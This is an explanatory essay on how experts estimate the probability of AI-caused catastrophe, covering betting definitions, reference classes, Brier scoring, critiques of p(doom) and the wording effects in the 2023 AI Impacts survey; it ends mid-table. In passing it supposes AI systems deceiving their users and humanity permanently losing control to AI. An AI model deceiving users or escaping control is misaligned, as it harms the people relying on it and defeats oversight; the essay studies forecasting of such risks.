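# Eliciting expert probabilities on AI catastrophe when no base rate exists

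## What does a probability mean for an event that has never happened?

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject for numerical answers to questions that existing data cannot settle. Researchers have used it to ask how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a similarly large catastrophe. People in the AI industry call the answer p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

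Officials have a practical reason to want a probability for an event that has never happened. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The assessment, by the research organisation RAND (2024), covers AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI the way astronomers estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, by counting thousands of small ones and extrapolating.

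Experts give officials widely differing probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10% to 20% but said that anyone who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess". In the same week of September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). US lawmakers then sought new AI rules, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Some of the spread comes from people meaning different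 things by doom. But *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a worried group's estimate of 25% was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%, and there is no record of past cases to show which group is right.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On the frequency view, a probability is the number of times something happened divided by the number of cases in which it could have happened. This works well for dice and car accidents but badly for anything that happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once. It has landed heads either every time or never, so its probability of heads is 1 or 0, even if the coin is fair. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this limitation and held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person. By that standard,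 there is no answer to how probable an AI catastrophe is.

The experts above are giving subjective probabilities, not reporting counts. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. It depends on the person as well as the event, so two people with different information can hold different subjective probabilities without either having made a mistake.

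The usual way to define a subjective probability is with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If you would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at 10p, your subjective probability is 10%. For some events, this test doesn't work if taken literally. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when he would probably have had no use for the money. Philosophers therefore tend to speak of the price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

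Betting prices also show whether an expert's probabilities are consistent. Suppose an expert gives AI extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. These probabilities are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Someone could sell the expert the 2050 ticket for 10p and buy the 2100 ticket from them for 5p, and the expert would lose at least 5p whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call probabilities that don't allow one coherent.

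Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person who says 0.01% and a person who says 99.99% can both pass it. Choosing between them requires some link between their numbers and the world.

### Base rates, and the cases one chooses to count

The most familiar basis for a probability is the base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. A car insurer starts from the accident record of drivers in the same city and can then narrow the class by age or type of car. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses this example and suggests that an insurer's estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate.

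The choice of reference class matters more when the case is more unusual. Even a person's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one counts men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the person may be all of these. When a Greek exit from the euro looked possible in 2015, one could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, used that case to argue that events which look unique usually resemble other events. AI can also be compared with other cases, but the comparisons give very different probabilities.

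According to the blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, none of the many technologies people have invented has caused a catastrophe by the post's definition. The raw base rate for human extinction from a new technology is therefore zero. But past survival does not prove that the next invention is safe, so a careful estimator adds something to the count before dividing. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used a standard starting assumption that amounts to adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. If the record held 100 harmless inventions, this would give 0.5 divided by 101, or about 0.5%. The same record would give about 1% if we added one whole imaginary case of each kind, or 4.5% if we kept the half cases but sorted the inventions into ten families and counted those. Freitas-Groff's own estimates for a threatening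 invention ranged from 0.61% to 6.33% and came with a warning that they depend heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

One possible reference class for AI catastrophe is the extinction of species. More than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, but if a species lasts a million years on average, its chance of dying out in a given century is about one in 10,000, or 0.01%. Freitas-Groff looked instead at particular threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, and found no risk above 0.056% over fifty years. Such low figures may be biased, since only a species that has survived can examine its own record.

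A third comparison, the arrival of a more capable species, gives much higher numbers. Large animals died out in many places soon after humans arrived, and invasive mammals have wiped out island birds. Freitas-Groff estimated the share of existing species that a newly capable one drives to extinction, and the results ranged from 0 to 67% depending on which cases were counted. The type of average alone changed the result more than tenfold, from a weighted average of 6.7% with ordinary averaging to 0.5% with geometric averaging, which is less affected by large values.

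Freitas-Groff's starting numbers for extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six across all the comparisons. Critics call this sort of exercise reference-class tennis, because each side can respond with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff replied that it at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high number, namely what humans did to other animals. That seems a fair defence of the exercise as a way to locate a disagreement, but it does not make the result a measurement. For an unprecedented event, forecasters still use personal judgement, but to choose the class instead of the final number. People still dispute whether policy should use numbers obtained this way at all.

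### Uncertainty about chance and uncertainty about facts

A person can be unsure how a die will land because the result does not exist yet, and studying the die more will not help much. A person can also be unsure what a letter in a sealed envelope says, even though its contents are already fixed and anyone who opens it will know them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in Scientific American, shows both kinds of uncertainty with one coin. Before the toss, most people happily give heads a probability of 50%. Spiegelhalter then tosses the coin, peeks, covers it and asks again. The result is now settled and his own probability is 0 or 1, but 50% is still a sensible answer for someone who has not looked.

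Risk analysts call uncertainty about chance "aleatory" (or "aleatoric") and uncertainty about facts "epistemic". Most real questions involve both. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of a star on the next roll is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But you have positive evidence for only one star in six faces, and at most four faces could have one. So 1/6 measures how much evidence there is for a star, 1/3 estimates how likely a star is, and 4/6 measures how far the evidence allows for a star.

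In Lohn's view, uncertainty about AI comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. Experts do not know, for example, when an AI system would deceive its users or how a society would respond. A single percentage does not show the extent of this ignorance. Lohn illustrates this by splitting an expert's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. An expert with values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would report a probability of 25%. So would an expert with values of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way, because in both cases a quarter of the expert's evidence favours catastrophe.

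The distinction also affects the numbers people give. In experiments reported in *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, about 200 people gave probabilities on questions from twelve topics and rated how much each question depended on knowledge and how much on chance. Answers were further from 50% on topics that people saw more as matters of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.90 across topics. Answers averaged 36 percentage points from 50% on questions about oceans, but only 11 on questions about soccer. Because topics differ in many other ways, a further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers kept the task the same and only nudged people towards thinking of knowledge or of chance. Answers then averaged 20 points from 50% in the knowledge group and 17 in the chance group, a much smaller gap than the one between oceans and soccer. Still, an AI expert who thinks the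 facts about advanced AI already determine whether a catastrophe will happen may give a more extreme number than a colleague who has the same evidence but pictures many ways the century could go.

### How to score a forecast

The other link between subjective probabilities and the world is that forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened once a forecasting question resolves, meaning its outcome is known.

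A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance of rain when they gave high probabilities.

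Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. What this forecaster lacks is resolution, the ability to give different numbers on occasions when the event really is more or less likely. (Resolution in this sense has nothing to do with a question resolving.)

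The Brier score captures both qualities. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several forecasts, it is the average of these squared differences, and lower is better. Brier's original scale ran from 0 to 2, but the scale now in common use runs from 0 to 1, which halves his values. Brier gave ten real forecasts for a period in which it rained three times, and they scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

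*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a formula by Allan Murphy that explains these figures. The average score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a term for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. With rain on three occasions in ten, the uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The forecaster who always says 30% scores exactly 0.21. The one who always says 20% scores 0.01 higher for being ten points off, and the real forecasts did better than 0.21 because they had resolution.

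Forecasters who know the scoring formula may be tempted to report probabilities they don't believe to improve their scores, and Brier designed his score with this in mind. A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which forecasters expect the highest reward when they report the probability they believe. For example, if the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance expects the highest reward from reporting 10%.

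| Reported probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward at a belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.91 for reporting it honestly, compared with 0.90 for rounding down to zero. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes that, in general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects to lose (q − p)² compared with reporting p. This loss is zero only when q equals p. The squaring is essential because if the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected reward would be 0.82 for an honest 10% and 0.90 for a report of zero, so the formula would reward people for reporting small risks as zero.

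Judging whether a forecaster is calibrated requires many outcomes, not one forecast of one event. A forecaster who says 10% learns almost nothing if the event doesn't happen, because events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. If the event does happen, that is compatible with 10% too. Even ten separate forecasts of 10% settle little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see none of the ten events happen about 35% of the time.

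Existential risk is the extreme case. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe it as a field with slow feedback on accuracy, and after an extinction nobody would be left to be paid for a good forecast or to learn from it. Carl Sagan, quoted in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, complained that apocalyptic predictions cannot be put to an experimental test, "at least not more than once". If people are still here in 2100, an expert who gave extinction by that date 10% and one who gave it 0.1% will both have seen the outcome they thought most likely. The second will have the better Brier score on that question, but that one result can't show which of them was calibrated.

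## Is a number without a base rate worth asking for?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's guess is not such a reason.

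### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory from which the number follows, or personal judgement backed by a good record. They argue that all three fail for AI.

Critics say past cases can't supply a base rate because the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that this is a matter of degree, which leaves open how unusual an event must be before a number stops being useful.

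A good enough theory can support a probability even without past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid researchers can use physics to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Their assumptions are much shakier than those behind the asteroid calculations, and their estimates don't address whether such a system could be controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that AI risk lacks an adequate theory, and none of the replies below supplies one.

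The remaining reason to trust such a forecast is the forecaster's judgement, but skill at one kind of question need not carry over to another. Few people would believe a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Skill at forecasting rare events is also hard to measure, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with two imaginary forecasters. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every smaller risk. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one question in a hundred then has a true probability below 1%, and the overstatement worsens the average Brier score by about 0.0000003. Each forecaster would have to answer something like a trillion questions before a difference that small could be distinguished from luck.

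The trillion figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, about 800 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. So overstating small risks is very hard to detect, but not impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their approach since 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they made predictions about AI without probabilities and urged governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it will start improving itself. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. The four theses that summarise their view do not withdraw the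 2024 argument.

### What happens without a number

A decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a government rejects a £1 billion safeguard that would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. If it weighs costs against expected losses, it is acting as if the risk of that catastrophe were below 0.1%. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem, asking how they can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

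This seems to me a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can do without probabilities, but it doesn't meet the demand that probabilities be justified, because an implied probability of less than 0.1% needs justification as much as a stated one does.

Officials who avoid numbers usually use words instead, and words can hide disagreement. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant, and their answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1 (20% to 80%) (*Communicating Uncertainty*, Issues in Science and Technology). *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives a more serious example. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success,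 but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly took it to mean something better.

People can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Still, two people who say 15% and 0.1% know that they disagree, which they might never discover if both said "unlikely".

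### How far forecasting skill reaches

The best evidence that judgement can work without an obvious base rate comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers in the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria. Mellers and colleagues report that the team's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The top 2% of forecasters each year, known as superforecasters, stayed accurate in later years, which luck would not explain. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information.

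Most of those questions resolved quickly, and records of longer forecasts are poor. Muehlhauser's *How feasible is long range forecasting* looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to check and few came with probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) had better data for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change.

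One way to measure skill on such questions is to compare a case where the event happened with one where it did not, and see how often the first had the higher forecast. Guessing would give 50%. A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that nuclear specialists scored 98% at 5 years and 97% at 25, while generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and accuracy fell from 86% to 75%. The researchers suggest that countries acquire nuclear weapons through a fairly regular process, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

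This is real long-range skill, but the events were not very rare. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved yes, and the researchers had chosen slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. The answer scale also went up in steps of ten points, and 65% of answers were zero. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 3% one.

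Tetlock and colleagues also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Specialists gave this an 11% chance within 25 years, and other forecasters gave it 18%. No such use had occurred by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse. The 100-year forecasts hardly differed, at 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record did not help in choosing between them.

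Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how fast this success declines on less ordinary ones.

### The dispute over tail risks

Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for extreme risks, however good the forecasters are. His argument concerns fat-tailed quantities, such as pandemic deaths, where a few extreme cases account for most of the total. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) calls the use of tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade". It recommends studying the shape of the whole distribution and taking precautions early, even when the evidence is poor, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane before takeoff.

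In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organisers had picked questions that experts gave between a 10% and a 90% chance, so that forecasters could learn from quick results. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argued that precaution needs probabilities. Someone can tell a worst-case story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and a government that can't dismiss some of these stories as too improbable would have to ban everything. But they admitted that nobody had tested whether their methods improve forecasts of very rare events.

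A forecaster could get the probability of a catastrophe exactly right and still know very little about the danger. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) show this with a formula in *The Probability Conflation*. If a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths, but this leaves out how far above a million the toll might go. With the fat-tailed distributions they use, the full figure is 10,000 × α/(α − 1), where α measures how quickly larger tolls become less likely. That gives 20,000 expected deaths if α is 2, and 110,000 if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, as they believe it is for pandemics and wars, there is no finite expected toll.

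The formula matters less for human extinction than for pandemics, because the death toll cannot exceed the number of people alive. The objection has some merit for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because the toll could be up to ten times that threshold. Tetlock and colleagues have the better argument on the need for probabilities, since Taleb's passenger also has to judge how likely the pilot is to crash. But neither side has evidence that anyone can estimate small probabilities well.

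### Ambiguity and ranges

People often treat a guessed probability differently from one they can calculate. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You win a prize if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on.

No single subjective probability can explain both choices. If you prefer the first urn whether you are betting on red or on black, you must think the chances of drawing red and black from the second urn are each below 50%. But every ball is red or black, so those two chances must add up to 100%. Uncertainty about the probability itself is called ambiguity, and the question of AI extinction involves far more of it than a coin toss does.

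One proposal is to let people report a range or set of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probabilities, instead of a single number. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 10% would buy the £1 ticket from the previous section for 0.1p or less, sell it for 10p or more, and do neither in between. A range can also distinguish the two experts in Lohn's example who both reported 25%. The well-informed expert would still say 25%, while the one with almost no evidence would report a range of 0.1% to 99.7%.

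Ranges also have drawbacks. The expert must defend two numbers instead of one, and a range is harder to score. An expert who says "0 to 100%" can never be wrong. If an expert gives a range for next year's rainfall, we can later check whether the rainfall fell inside it, but we can't check a range for the probability of a single event this way because nobody observes the true probability.

How much a range helps depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, its probability is between 0.1% and 10%, and a safeguard would eliminate the risk. The safeguard is then worth between £1 billion and £100 billion.

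| Cost of the safeguard | Worth buying if the risk is above | At a risk of 0.1% | At a risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.5 billion | 0.05% | Buy | Buy |
| £20 billion | 2% | Don't buy | Buy |
| £200 billion | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The range is enough to decide whether to buy the cheapest and the most expensive safeguards, but for the £20 billion one, a government needs an extra rule. It buys the safeguard if it plans for the worst case or takes the ordinary average of the two ends, about 5%. It doesn't if it takes the geometric average, 1%. The choice between these rules doesn't depend on any fact about AI. However, experts no longer have to agree on a number, only on whether the risk is above or below 2%.

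Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Their test is stricter than the table's, since if the risk is negligible, even the £0.5 billion safeguard must have other benefits that justify its cost. They also warn about people who treat extinction as an almost infinite loss because it rules out all future generations. With a loss that large, any probability above zero justifies any cost, so the range of estimates no longer affects the decision.

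### Pandemic influenza in 2005

Experts had already given probabilities for a feared catastrophe in October 2005, when the H5N1 bird flu virus was spreading in Asia. Before a meeting on the threat, researchers asked 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields for the probability that the virus would become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years. To count, the virus had to be able to pass through at least two generations of human infections.

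The median probability was about 15% among the medical experts (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2006) and 60% among the others (Carnegie Mellon, *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic*, 2006). Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the non-medical experts may have seen how worried the medical ones were and assumed that the probability must be high. Public discussion offered little to correct that impression. For example, Perspectives in Health (2005) reported that experts thought an H5N1 pandemic "quite likely", but gave no number.

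For many decisions, the gap between 15% and 60% would not have mattered. The medical experts' median best-case estimate was 20 million deaths worldwide if the virus began to spread efficiently. Even a 15% chance of that means roughly 3 million expected deaths, enough to justify a great deal of preparation. The experts also gave less than a 1% chance that the United States would have adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs in time, which showed where preparation was weakest.

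No H5N1 pandemic occurred in those three years, which is weak evidence for the lower number. President George W. Bush had outlined a national pandemic strategy on 1 November 2005, and *Avian Influenza Facts and Fiction* (2005) says it sought $7.1 billion in emergency funds. The survey's results were published the following March, so their publication cannot have prompted the request. The researchers later proposed a method that combines scenarios with probabilities in *Analyzing disaster risks and plans* (Fischhoff, Bruin and colleagues, 2006).

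The flu experts had an easier task than anyone asked about AI extinction. They could look back on several earlier flu pandemics, and their question would resolve in three years. They also knew exactly which event they were judging.

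## What have experts been asked about AI catastrophe, and do they answer the same question?

Surveys have often asked AI researchers vaguer questions than the one the flu experts answered in 2005. Many headlines have said that these researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a figure from the 2023 survey of AI authors organised by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reported the full results. The survey's sampling was careful, but its questions are harder to defend.

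### Who answered the 2023 survey

AI Impacts emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

Of the people invited, 85% didn't answer, and those who fear AI may have been keener to take part. To limit this bias, the organisers gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk in the invitation, although it linked to earlier surveys from which recipients could have learned more. They also paid $50 for about 16 minutes' work, because more people had responded in a pilot group that was offered money than in one that wasn't.

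After the survey, the researchers looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. These gaps distort the results only if the underrepresented groups hold different views from the others. The median probability given for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents.

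A better check uses people's interest in the subject. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median answer on extinction was still 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, so a surplus of worried people could have raised the average and the number of high answers, but it wouldn't explain the median. (The journal article's appendix also says that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than 10%. That can't be right if the median for the same group was 5%, as another of its tables seems to show.)

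None of these checks measures the opinions of people who declined. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who didn't take part because of their views. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Only 12 did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

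That link was for the edition of the survey that AI Impacts ran in 2024. AI Impacts promised in the FAQ to publish the results soon, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, promised the same in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The 2023 edition is still the latest with published results.

### Three versions of one question

To find out how much the wording mattered, the organisers wrote three versions of their extinction question and gave each participant one at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives the exact words. Each version began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and gave the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version ended with a deadline.

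| Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of people gave very high numbers.

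The median probability was twice as high when the question asked about human extinction caused by an inability to control advanced AI as when it asked about extinction caused by advances in AI generally. The first event can't be more likely than the second, because any extinction caused by an inability to control advanced AI is also caused by advances in AI.

Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had much the same beliefs. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3.2 points between the two means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 edition also found medians of 5% and 10%, though with only about 150 answers to each of these versions. Something in the wording, rather than a difference between the groups, therefore probably raised the answers.

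The answers rose less than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in the share of high answers can move the median from one to the other. The median was 5% when 47% of people answered 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did.

The answers may have risen because losing control of AI is easier to picture than unspecified "advances". People often judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that contains it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only what would follow from it, which would be a different question with a higher answer. The survey can't separate these explanations.

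AI Impacts argues that the answers to the three versions support one another. The risk within 100 years can't exceed the risk over all time, and the risk from one cause can't exceed the risk from all causes, so medians of at least 5% on the two narrower versions would imply at least 5% for AI risk as a whole. This reasoning would work for one consistent person, but the group's answers already violate that rule. The 5% figure doesn't depend on the argument, though, because the median for the broadest version was also 5%.

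Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Respondents may have thought nearly all the risk falls in the next century, or paid little attention to the deadline.

Everyone also received a fourth question, in which they were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was 9% and only 38% of people gave 10% or more.

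The mean here was little more than half that of the broadest extinction question. One would expect it to be higher, because assuming that the technology exists rules out one way of avoiding catastrophe, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. It may have been lower because people had to divide their probability among five outcomes.

### What an unclear question leaves open

The broadest question in the 2023 survey was unclear because respondents had to decide several things for themselves, including which outcomes it covered. AI Impacts added "disempowerment" to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if people survive. It admits that nobody can tell how much of the resulting probability is for literal extinction, but suspects the share is low because some respondents commented on other kinds of disaster.

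The word "causing" is also unclear. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, or a general launches nuclear missiles after an AI system gives a false warning. One respondent may count both cases as AI catastrophes, while another blames the terrorists and the general. If the question sets no deadline, one respondent may think of the next fifty years and another of the next ten thousand. Respondents must also decide what to assume, including whether anyone will build very advanced AI.

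These choices can lead people with the same beliefs about AI risk to give very different answers. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans by 2100, and that without it there will be no AI catastrophe this century. If someone does build it, they think there is a 4% chance that it drives humans extinct by 2100, and a further 16% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

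| What the respondent takes "catastrophe" to mean | Allowing for the chance that nobody builds such AI | Assuming somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% | 4% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 10% | 20% |

Suppose Ana and Ben are asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. Ana takes catastrophe to mean extinction and allows for the chance that nobody builds the AI, so she answers 2%. Ben also counts loss of control and assumes the AI will be built, so he answers 20%. A reader would conclude that Ben is ten times as worried as Ana. An analyst who averaged their answers would report 11%, which neither of them believes under either definition, whether or not the AI is assumed to be built. Two people may also both answer 5% while disagreeing about almost everything.

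Decision analysts check their questions with the clarity test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the whole future and measure anything could answer yes or no without having to interpret the question. "Will it be warm tomorrow?" fails, but "Will the temperature at Heathrow's weather station go above 20°C tomorrow?" passes.

The 2023 extinction questions fail the clairvoyant test. Suppose that by 2090 AI systems run nearly every company and ministry, that people live comfortably and still vote, and that nobody could switch the systems off. A clairvoyant who knew every fact about this world still couldn't say whether humanity had suffered disempowerment as severe as extinction. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered. Such interviews are good for finding phrases that people misread, but the organisers can't learn from them whether thousands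 of later respondents will have extinction or disempowerment in mind.

A question can pass the test and still miss what people care about. "Will the human population be zero on 1 January 2100?" is clear, but the answer would be no even if only a few thousand survivors were living underground. The question's writer has to choose which disasters to leave out.

### A defined event and two possible futures

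The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute counted an event as a global catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. It asked separately about catastrophes directly caused by AI and catastrophes from any source.

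Forecasters also gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts' answers on AI-related catastrophe:

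| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
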